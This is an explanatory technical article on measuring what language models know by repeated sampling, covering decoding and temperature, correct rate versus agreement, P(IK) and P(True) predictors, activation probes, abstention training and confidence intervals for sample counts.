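# Measuring what a language model knows by repeated sampling, and what greedy decoding hides

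## How a model produces an answer, and what it could mean to know one

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question gets a single answer, and its wording is a poor guide to the probability the model assigned to it. Repeated sampling is a way to estimate that probability. An experimenter asks the model the same question K times, with some randomness in each answer, and counts how many of the K answers are correct, or how many are the same. Researchers treat the count as a measure of how well the model knows the fact.

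The mechanics behind the count are well understood. What "knows" means here is much less settled.

### From probabilities to an answer

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) treat question answering as next-token prediction. In their example, the input is the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by a cue for the answer. The model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and "Charles" should be very likely. When "Charles" is added to the input and the model runs again, "Darwin" should be the most likely token.

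The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. For a question q and an answer a with tokens a₁ to aₙ:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Suppose "Charles" has probability 0.9, and "Darwin" after "Charles" has probability 0.95. Then the exact string "Charles Darwin" has probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. "Darwin" alone gives the same answer but is a different string with its own probability. The probability that the model names Darwin is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that name him.

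A decoding rule picks a token from the probabilities at each step. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that these choices are only locally best, because a very probable word may follow a less probable one. Suppose the question asks for a city. "New" has probability 0.45 as the first token and "Boston" has 0.40. After "New", "York" has probability 0.5, and "Orleans" and "Haven" share the rest. Greedy decoding returns "New York", which has probability 0.225, even though "Boston" is more probable at 0.40.

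Greedy decoding always returns an answer that has more than half of the total probability. The answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, none of which is larger than 1, so each token must have more than half of the probability at its own step. The output is the same whether the answer has 51% of the probability or 99%. Below half, greedy decoding may miss the most probable answer, as the New York example shows.

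Sources disagree about how widely greedy decoding is used. Jurafsky and Martin write that practitioners avoid it with large models because the text is generic and repetitive. Wang and colleagues call it widely used and cite Google's technical report on its Gemini models. Much of the disagreement is probably due to differences in output length. Repetition spoils an essay but hardly matters in a two-word answer, where getting the same answer each time is convenient. Greedy decoding guarantees the same answer only under fixed conditions, however. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, note that a hosted service may group requests differently from one moment to the next, which can shift the probabilities slightly before any token is chosen.

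The alternative is to sample: to draw the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. Here a setting called temperature comes in. Before there are probabilities there are raw scores, one per token, and the model converts the scores z into probabilities p by the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula leaves the model's own probabilities as they are. A lower T sharpens them and a higher T flattens them. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

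| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, so the greedy choice is the same in every row. Sampling picks a different token about 13% of the time at T = 0.5 and more than half of the time at T = 2. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, so software that offers this setting usually switches to greedy decoding.

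At T = 1, the chance of drawing a given answer is exactly P(a | q), so the share of samples that give an answer estimates that answer's probability. This is why repeated sampling can recover what the greedy answer hides. At any other temperature, the share estimates a probability altered by the temperature rather than the one the model assigned.

### Questions without the book

Most of this work uses closed-book question answering, in which the model gets a short factual question without documents or a search engine. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, named the task and compared it to an exam for which students must memorise the material. They trained Google's T5 models of several sizes to answer questions this way, using greedy decoding. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, a model with 220 million parameters (the numbers that training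 adjusts) scored 29.1%, and one with about 11 billion scored 50.1%.

In a closed-book test, the model gets no relevant passage, so a correct answer has to come from its parameters or from a guess. When the input includes a relevant passage, the model can read the answer from it, so accuracy measures reading as well as memory. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that, in a family of small models called nanochat, every version became much more accurate when given a passage from its own training data, and the relative gain shrank as the models grew.

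Experimenters worry that a model may guess correctly, which is one reason they like questions with a single, specific answer. Such questions are also easy to grade. But the results mostly concern trivia, and applying them to reasoning or long explanations requires further argument.

### Three senses of knowing

Philosophers would ask for more than a correct answer. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, one of which requires a true belief to fit with everything that follows from it. The researchers tried this definition on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. Because these answers contradict each other, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals under this definition. The researchers also surveyed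 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, on whether language models currently know anything. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists split almost evenly.

Experiments on factual recall mostly leave coherence and justification aside. They use one of three working definitions of knowledge, each based on something an experimenter can compute.

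By the simplest definition, a model knows an answer if it produces that answer when asked. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, formally defines a model as having mastered a piece of knowledge if its output for the corresponding question belongs to the set of correct answers. This definition is ambiguous because a model has many possible outputs for one question, and the decoding rule determines which of them the experimenter sees.

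In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) raise this objection and propose a definition based on ranking. A model knows the answer if it scores correct answers above plausible wrong ones. The score can be the answer's probability or another quantity computed from the model, so whether a model counts as knowing the answer depends on which score is used.

Under a third definition, a model knows a fact only if it gives the right answer under every reasonable wording. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but gives Hamburg when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". It would be odd to say that this model knows the capital of Germany. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) adopts this strict rule and extends it to reversed questions, so that a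 model has to name the club where the band Oasis played its first gig and also name the band, given the club. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule, counting knowledge as accessible if any equivalent wording, instruction or decoding setting produces the correct answer. Many facts will meet the looser rule but fail the strict one.

The definitions can give very different results for a single fact. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo", which the researchers also accepted as correct, 0.012.

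If knowing means producing the answer, the model does not know who makes the bus. Greedy decoding returns "BMW" because it has more than half of the probability, and sampling at T = 1 would give "Volvo" about once in eighty draws. The full name "Volvo Buses" did not appear in 1,000 samples.

Ranking by probability also puts "BMW" first. But the researchers also scored the candidates with a probe, a small classifier that learns from a model's internal activations to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong candidates, so by that ranking the model knows the answer perfectly. However, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" only a 0.465 chance of being correct and "Volvo" a 0.080 chance, so a user who accepted only answers above 0.5 would have rejected both.

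The model also fails under the every-wording rule, because one failed wording is enough. The experiment used only one wording, so it doesn't show whether the model would pass the looser test of Kim and colleagues. A question about "the B58 bus" might well get the right answer, but the word "bus" rules out the engine, and Kim and colleagues allow only rewordings that add no hints. Even the rare correct samples may not show knowledge, because "Volvo" appears in the question and the model may have copied it without remembering who builds the bus.

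### Correct rate and agreement

An experimenter can compute two measures from K sampled answers. The correct rate is the fraction of the K answers that are correct, and computing it requires a gold answer, meaning a reference answer to grade against. Agreement is the fraction that give the most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so it requires no gold answer.

*KA2L* (2026), which uses sampling to choose training questions for language models, reports ten samples of a model's answer to where Häagen-Dazs comes from. The model sometimes answered the United States, which is correct, and sometimes Poland or Scandinavia. Suppose six answers had been the United States, three Poland and one Scandinavia. The correct rate and the agreement would both be 0.6. If six had been Poland and three the United States, agreement would still be 0.6, but the correct rate would be 0.3. If all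 ten answers had been Poland, agreement would be perfect and the correct rate would be zero.

When a question has one correct answer and the grader treats all its phrasings as the same, the correct rate can't exceed agreement, because the correct answers form a single group and agreement is the size of the largest group. The two are equal exactly when the correct answer is the most common one or ties for it. Agreement doesn't give a lower bound on the correct rate, which is the bound someone without a gold answer would want.

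Discussions of "consistency" often blur this distinction. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no commonly accepted definition of the word. Some researchers draw many outputs for one prompt, while others compare outputs across paraphrases of the prompt. Under the paraphrase definition in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), a model is inconsistent if it says *Seinfeld* "originally aired" on NBC but "premiered" on ABC. A model that named the same wrong network both times would count as consistent, since the definition does not require factual correctness. In either sense, a highly consistent model can be wrong every time. "Agreement" is the safer word for repeated samples of one prompt.

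The correct rate has a better claim to measure knowledge. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) even use the term "ground truth" for the fraction of correct samples at T = 1. They needed a target for training a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. The term is fair for that purpose, because the model has a definite total probability of giving a correct answer, and the correct rate estimates it more closely as K grows.

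But this is a truth about the model's behaviour under one prompt and one temperature. Kadavath and colleagues put ten example questions and answers before each trivia question, mainly to keep the answers in the right format, and a different prompt could have produced a different rate. The rate can also be high where there is little to know. In a footnote they credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four. (Agreement would be very low, since this question has dozens of correct answers and the ceiling no longer applies.)

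It is harder to say whether the correct rate also measures what the model has stored. For the Volvo bus question the rate is close to 0.01, which accurately describes how Gemma answers at T = 1. But if the probe's ranking is sound, that rate poorly describes what the model's parameters contain.

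## Choosing what to count: the correct rate, agreement, and the model's own prediction

Measuring either the correct rate or agreement requires many samples for every question. Kadavath and colleagues wanted an estimate before the model had answered, so they trained models to predict the correct rate from the question alone. They called the prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know", and the sampled rate "ground-truth P(IK)".

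*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) still uses the sampling half of their method. It samples 20 answers per question at T = 1, which gives 21 possible rates from 0/20 to 20/20. It calls the sampled rate itself P(IK), so anyone comparing papers has to check what P(IK) refers to in each one.

### Training a model on its own record

Kadavath and colleagues worked with four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They drew 30 answers to each TriviaQA training question at T = 1, using the ten-example prompt, and graded each answer by comparing strings.

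They turned the fraction correct into training data by copying the question. If 20 of the 30 answers were correct, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". This works because of the loss function they used, cross-entropy, which charges −log p for each "I know" copy and −log(1 − p) for each "I don't know" copy, where p is the model's prediction. The total for this question is

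L(p) = −20 log p − 10 log(1 − p)

and it is smallest where 20/p = 10/(1 − p), at p = 2/3. A predictor that minimises the loss on this question therefore outputs its correct rate.

The prediction comes from a value head, a small extra output that gives one number instead of a probability for every token. The researchers trained the whole model together with the head and read the number at the last token of the question. They also considered having the model write its confidence as a percentage, in steps of ten, but kept the value head after early experiments showed no major gain.

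P(IK) depends on the prompt as well as on what the model has memorised. When the researchers asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%, even though training had used only questions without added context. On mathematical word problems, good hints raised P(IK) most, hints that led to a wrong answer raised it less, and hints taken from a different problem lowered it. P(IK) is therefore best read as a forecast of success under a particular prompt.

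### Scoring the predictions

Two numbers summarise how good such forecasts are. The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, define it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. For P(IK), a positive case is a known question, which Kadavath and colleagues took to mean one where more than half of the samples were correct. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

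The other number is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the prediction pᵢ and the outcome cᵢ, which is 1 for a known question and 0 for an unknown one:

B = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

Lower is better, and a predictor that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25.

Suppose two known questions get predictions of 0.9 and 0.6, and two unknown ones get 0.7 and 0.2. The known question has the higher prediction in three of the four possible known-unknown pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The Brier score is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.04)/4 = 0.175. Halving every prediction preserves their order and therefore the AUROC, but worsens the Brier score to 0.231. The halved predictions are poorly calibrated, meaning they don't match how often the model succeeds.

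On held-out TriviaQA questions, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. Part of that Brier score would remain even if the model predicted every correct rate perfectly. For example, a question with a correct rate of 0.6 counts as known, so a prediction of exactly 0.6 still incurs a penalty of 0.16.

Kadavath and colleagues then tested the predictor on tasks it had not been trained on. They compared a version trained only on trivia with one trained on the first four tasks below. LAMBADA asks for a missing word in a passage. GSM8K consists of school math word problems, and neither version was trained on it.

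| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The arithmetic row shows why both metrics are necessary. After training on trivia alone, the model ordered arithmetic questions better than it ordered trivia, but its Brier score was worse because its probabilities were off. On LAMBADA it gave low predictions to almost everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 is far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 0.5. Predictions on new tasks were mostly too low, although training on four tasks made them too high on GSM8K. The GSM8K Brier scores look better than they should, because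 the model failed most of those problems and a low prediction was nearly always safe. This predictor could be of some use for ranking questions in a new subject, but not where a prediction of 70% has to mean that the model answers correctly 70% of the time.

### What a high rate can hide

Even a perfectly calibrated predictor of the correct rate can mislead if that rate is a poor measure of knowledge. For example, a model asked for a composite integer between 1 and 100 could name integers in that range at random and have a correct rate of 0.74, because 25 of the integers are prime, 1 is neither prime nor composite, and the other 74 are composite. Thirty samples would contribute about 22 "I know" copies and 8 "I don't know" copies, and the question would count as known. A predictor that output 0.74 would be exactly right about the rate, even though the model may not know what a composite number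 is.

Low agreement is evidence of ignorance only when a question has one right answer. A model that understood composites perfectly and picked one at random would scatter its answers almost as widely as a model that was guessing, so you couldn't distinguish the two by their agreement.

Kadavath and colleagues estimated the entropy of a model's answers, a measure of how widely its probability is spread across them, from 200 samples per question. On trivia, entropy was lower on average for questions that the model answered correctly. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, entropy predicted correctness less well as the models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked.

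A correction for chance helps with the composite integers. For multiple-choice tests, Kadavath and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. The same can be done with a correct rate r and a guessing rate g:

adjusted rate = (r − g) / (1 − g)

With g = 0.74, the random picker scores 0 and a model that always names a composite scores 1. For most trivia, g is close to zero, so the correction changes little. It matters more for yes-or-no questions and short lists of options, but g is hard to choose there because a model that replies "the United States" to every question about a country will beat uniform guessing without knowing any of the answers.

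### Self-knowledge or a sense of what is hard

A predictor could get a good P(IK) score by recognising questions that are hard for every model, without any information about the particular model it belongs to. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different training text. They took the TriviaQA questions that only one model answered correctly (650 for A and 826 for B) and compared the average predictions.

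| Which model answered correctly | Average prediction by A | Average prediction by B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model's predictions were higher on the questions it got right, so P(IK) carries a little information specific to the model. The differences were only 5.5 and 6.8 percentage points, the two sets of predictions overlapped heavily, and each model's average prediction was below one half even on questions that only that model answered correctly.

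Even a larger difference would not by itself prove that a model has special access to its own knowledge, because the researchers trained A's predictor on A's record of right and wrong answers. Another model could learn from the same record that A is good at geography and poor at sport, without seeing A's inner workings. To separate the effect of the record from that of the model, the researchers trained both models on both records. On A's record, both models had an AUROC of 0.863. On B's record, B did better than A, at 0.872 against 0.846. One positive result out of two, from a single pair of models, is weak evidence of special access.

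Newer experiments mostly agree. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B to predict from the question alone whether it would answer items correctly on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, and trained Qwen2.5 72B to predict Llama's success. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate, which limits what these results show. But the researchers also found little advantage for self-prediction in their other tests. When the predictors could also see Llama's answers, Qwen judged them better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the right answers.

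In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for self-knowledge in activations instead. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own activations or another model's for the same question. Across full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. But the three main models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a sign that one model would answer correctly was usually a sign that another would too.

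On the remaining questions, where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations predicted its correctness on factual questions modestly better than the other model's did. When the researchers added a larger model's activations to the comparison, the advantage for the three main models was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. Choosing only disagreements biases the test in favor of a model's own activations, since a probe that relies on the other model's signs of success will be wrong on these questions. But the same selection produced no advantage in mathematics, so this bias alone probably doesn't explain the result. Models seem to have a little private information about which facts they can recall, but most of what a P(IK) predictor learns is available from outside the model.

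### Asking the model about one answer

P(IK) concerns a question. P(True) concerns a proposed answer, and a model can supply it without extra training. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and the answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the "True" option. Software that uses other labels often rescales so that the two options sum to one:

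P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

Without worked examples in the prompt, the model's ratings of its own answers were poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding twenty examples mainly improved calibration, and helped less with telling right answers from wrong ones. With them, the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more accurate than its answers overall. Models still had difficulty judging their own answers. Answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model did the judging.

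The researchers improved the results further by first showing the model several of its own samples. In their example, the question is who the third president of the United States was, and the prompt lists five "brainstormed ideas": Thomas Jefferson twice, and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. The model then has to judge whether James Monroe is correct. This helped considerably on short answers and less on programs and worked mathematics solutions.

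The model may improve because the prompt now shows it how often its samples agree, which is a simpler explanation than that it benefits from considering alternatives. In all six worked examples of the fixed prompt that the researchers used to compare the two versions, the answers marked true appear three times among the five ideas, and the answers marked false appear once. A model could improve just by learning to count these repetitions. If that is what happens, the method would fail, as agreement does, on questions where the samples repeat the same error.

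P(True) scores from newer chat models still need recalibrating. Terven and colleagues measured P(True) for Qwen3-14B's answers to TriviaQA and got an AUROC of 0.779 but a Brier score of 0.314, which is worse than always answering 0.5. Fitting a two-parameter correction to 500 graded answers lowered the Brier score to 0.189 and left the AUROC unchanged, because the correction preserves the order of the scores. Xiao and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.807 and 0.707 for P(True) on MMLU answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, with the probabilities off by about 20 percentage points on average. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier seen a similar problem on multiple-choice questions after training a model with human feedback, and raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed it.

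### What each measure requires

| Measure | Gold answers | Answers generated for a new question | Training | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rate | Yes | K | None | Text of its answers |
| Agreement | No | K | None | Text of its answers |
| P(IK) | For the training questions | None | Yes | Weights or activations |
| P(True) | No | One, or several if the prompt shows other samples | None | Token probabilities |

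P(IK) needs repeated sampling only for training. The experimenter samples 30 answers to each training question, and afterwards a prediction takes less compute than generating a single answer. P(IK) also requires less access to the model than the table suggests. Xiao and colleagues found that another model can predict a model's success about as well as the model itself can. If that holds, an experimenter can train an open model on the graded answers of a closed one.

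P(True) seems to require the least computation when the company hosting the model exposes token probabilities. *Operadic consistency* (2026) reports experiments on twelve models accessed through hosted services, and these probabilities were available for only nine of them. For the other three, a user could still ask the True/False question many times and count the replies, but that would require the extra computation of repeated sampling.

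The correct rate is the obvious choice for studying how well a model knows facts with known answers, since P(IK) and P(True) are at best estimates of whether the model is right. The other measures are useful when there is no known answer or no budget for samples.

### Predicting the rate from activations

Recent work has largely replaced the value head with probes, which leave the model unchanged. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest probes. They recorded a model's activations at the end of each question, averaged them separately for questions it then answered correctly and incorrectly, and scored new questions by their position along the line between the two averages. These scores predicted correctness on TriviaQA with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.83 across six open models.

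A classifier given only a numerical summary of the question's text, with no access to the model, did slightly better than the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models. The probe did better on new subjects. After training on trivia, it scored between 0.73 and 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in, compared with 0.66 to 0.71 for the text classifier. Neither method got far above chance on GSM8K.

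These probes learned from one greedy answer per question, so the labels didn't record how probable that answer was. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) also takes its labels from a single attempt at each programming task. It reports an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a predictor that used only prompt length.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes to predict the sampled rate itself. They used 50 answers per question for smaller models and 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They scored the probes by Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they match. On competition mathematics problems, the probes reached 0.64 for two small Qwen models, compared with 0.47 for a predictor that used only the words of the problem.

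For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the researchers increased how much the model reasons before answering. The labels may explain some of this fall, because five samples allow only six different rates, and a model that solves most problems will often score five out of five, leaving many problems tied and little ranking to predict. But the AUROC for predicting whether the majority answer would be correct also fell, from 0.78 to 0.64, while the model's accuracy rose. A more flexible probe recovered much of that loss, reaching 0.76. A plausible reason for the decline is that a reasoning model works out much of its answer after reading the question, so activations at the end of the question can't yet reflect how that reasoning will turn out.

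The same activations were much better at predicting how hard human students had found the problems, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. Even so, the probe's estimate better predicted where the model would fail. Lugoloobi and colleagues used such estimates to send each problem to a model likely to solve it cheaply. On MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, they matched their best model's accuracy at about 70% lower cost.

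None of these results is clearly better than the AUROC of 0.864 that Kadavath and colleagues reported for trivia in 2022, although the models, questions and labels differ too much for a strict comparison. The probes take much less compute to train. The main weakness is still transfer to new kinds of task. The researchers used open models of at most 72 billion parameters, so it is not known how well the largest commercial systems can predict their own correct rates.

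### Sampled answers as labels for abstention

A prediction of success is most useful if the model acts on it by declining to answer. One approach is to sample first and train the model to express doubt where the samples fail. Researchers at Naver Cloud and two Korean universities do this in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026). They drew five answers per training question from Llama 3.2 3B at a temperature of 0.7, changing the example questions in the prompt each time, and had a larger model grade them. The correct rate r then set the weight of the question in training:

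w = (5r + 1) / 6

A question with five correct answers got full weight, and one with none got one-sixth weight. If no answer was correct, the researchers also added a special "I don't know" token after the gold answer, so the model learned to give an answer and then mark it as uncertain.

They compared the result with R-Tuning, an earlier method that sorts training questions into known and unknown. On HaluEval, a set of general questions, R-Tuning attached the token to 50.2% of correct answers, and the new method to 11.4%. On medical questions the figures were 75.3% and 21.6%. R-Tuning's flags on the medical questions were almost uninformative, because 82.9% of flagged answers were wrong, compared with about 80% of all its answers. Of the answers the new method flagged, 91.2% were wrong. Overall accuracy was 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points lower than after ordinary training.

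Zero out of five is a rough test of ignorance, however. If a model's true correct rate on a question is 0.2, it will miss all five times with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so many questions that the model sometimes gets right will be labeled "I don't know". The grader also matters, since the share of correct answers needlessly flagged on HaluEval rose from 11.4% to 25.4% when the researchers graded by exact string match instead. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that this kind of training can leave a model abstaining too much or too little.

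Reinforcement learning offers a way to skip the explicit labels. The model samples answers during training, earns a reward for correct ones, pays a penalty for wrong ones and gets zero for abstaining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs λ. If the chance of being correct is q, answering is worth more than abstaining when

q − λ(1 − q) > 0, or q > λ / (1 + λ)

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%. The threshold is then fixed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a user who wants to penalize errors differently generally has to retrain the model or choose another one.

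Terven and colleagues tried to avoid this by putting the threshold τ in the prompt. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 − τ, a wrong one gets −τ, and abstaining gets 0, so answering has a positive expected reward when q > τ. In twelve training runs on Qwen3-14B, none of the variations they tested gave a consistent gain. Part of the reason is that the training method compares each sampled response with the others for the same question. If all of them attempt an answer, τ lowers every reward by the same amount and cancels out, so the threshold has no direct effect on what the model learns from that question.

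*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes a method that trains the confidence estimate alongside the answers and reads it from the probabilities of a dedicated pair of tokens. When models write their confidence as text, as in the option that Kadavath and colleagues set aside, the numbers tend to collapse to a few values. On mathematics and programming tasks, reading the probabilities gave better accuracy and calibration than the competing methods and improved abstention.

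Terven and colleagues had more success with a separate selector, a copy of Qwen3-14B with a small set of added parameters that decides whether to release an answer. They trained it on graded answers to 2,000 trivia questions, with one greedy and three sampled answers per question. The selector released answers to 30.9% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 20.2% for P(True) after calibration, and 14.5% of the released answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%. Its AUROC was 0.852, against 0.779 for P(True).

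The researchers then applied the same selector to NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google. It again beat P(True), with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648. But 43% of the answers it released were wrong, and under the penalties the researchers had set, refusing every question would have scored higher.

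## Drawing and grading the samples: how many, at what temperature, and what counts as the same answer

Every measure and predictor described so far depends on how the experimenter samples and grades the answers. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers per question at T = 1. The Naver Cloud researchers drew 5 at T = 0.7 and changed the examples in the prompt each time, so a correct rate of 0.6 in their study doesn't mean the same thing as 0.6 in Kadavath's.

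### How many samples to draw

Suppose each sampled answer is an independent draw that is correct with probability p. This holds when every answer comes from a fresh call with the same prompt and settings. It fails if the experimenter asks for thirty answers in one reply, because the model's earlier answers then influence the later ones. With independent draws, the correct rate r from K samples has a standard error of

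SE = √(p(1 − p) / K)

The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.16 for 10 samples, 0.09 for 30 and 0.016 for 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

The textbook 95% interval is r ± 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from r because p is unknown. It fails when the answers are all correct or all wrong, because its width is then zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions and found that the interval contained the true accuracy too rarely, only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. The same arithmetic applies to repeated answers to one question.

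They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

[ r + z²/2K ± z √( r(1 − r)/K + z²/4K² ) ] / (1 + z²/K), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval for 20 correct answers out of 30 is 0.49 to 0.81. For 30 out of 30 it is 0.89 to 1, so a model with a perfect score could still be wrong one time in ten. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends this interval for small sets of right-or-wrong results.

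Sampling can also miss rare answers entirely. An answer with probability p has a (1 − p)ᴷ chance of not appearing in K samples. If it never appears, setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/K), or roughly 3/K.

| Samples | Lower limit if all are correct | Chance of missing an answer with p = 0.05 | Upper bound if none is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57 | 77% | 0.45 |
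| 10 | 0.72 | 60% | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 21% | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.6% | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | almost 0 | 0.003 |

Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 samples and "Volvo Buses" never appeared, which put its probability below about 0.003. With only 30 samples, they could not have ruled out a probability of 0.09.

The most common answer in a small sample may also not be the model's most likely answer. If two answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, nine samples will give the less likely one a majority about 38% of the time, and it takes roughly 270 samples to bring that down to 5%. Agreement is also biased upward, because it is the share of whichever answer was most common in the sample. With two equally likely answers, agreement averages 0.64 over nine samples and 0.57 over thirty, when the true value is 0.5.

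Thirty samples are enough to tell a rate of 0.9 from one of 0.5, but too few to show which of two answers with similar rates the model gives more often, or that it never gives a particular answer.

### Temperature and truncation

Temperature changes the quantity that the samples estimate. Dividing the scores by T is the same as raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is one. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, then at T = 0.5 the first has

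0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52 = 0.69

and the second has 0.31. At T = 2 the split is 0.55 to 0.45. Correct rates of 0.69, 0.60 and 0.55 could all come from the same model with the same probabilities, so rates taken at different temperatures can't be compared.

The problem is worse for longer answers, because temperature acts at every token and can change the ranking of whole answers. In the earlier city example, "Boston" has probability 0.40 and "New York" 0.225 at T = 1. Suppose "Orleans" and "Haven" each follow "New" a quarter of the time, and the remaining 15% at the first step is spread thinly over many other cities. At T = 0.25, "New York" becomes the more likely answer, with probability about 0.55 compared with 0.38 for "Boston".

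The best temperature for catching errors may not be the right one for measuring probability. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) scored each question by how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings. On TriviaQA, these scores separated right answers from wrong ones best at T = 0.5, which balanced the accuracy of samples at lower temperatures against their variety at higher ones.

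Raising the temperature seems to be a poor substitute for drawing more samples when looking for rare correct answers. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on 14 models, using tasks with many valid outputs, such as stories. Valid and invalid tokens were mixed together among the less probable ones, so raising the temperature moved much of the probability to invalid tokens before it recovered the rare valid ones. A factual question usually has far fewer valid answers, so there is even less reason to expect the extra variety to be correct.

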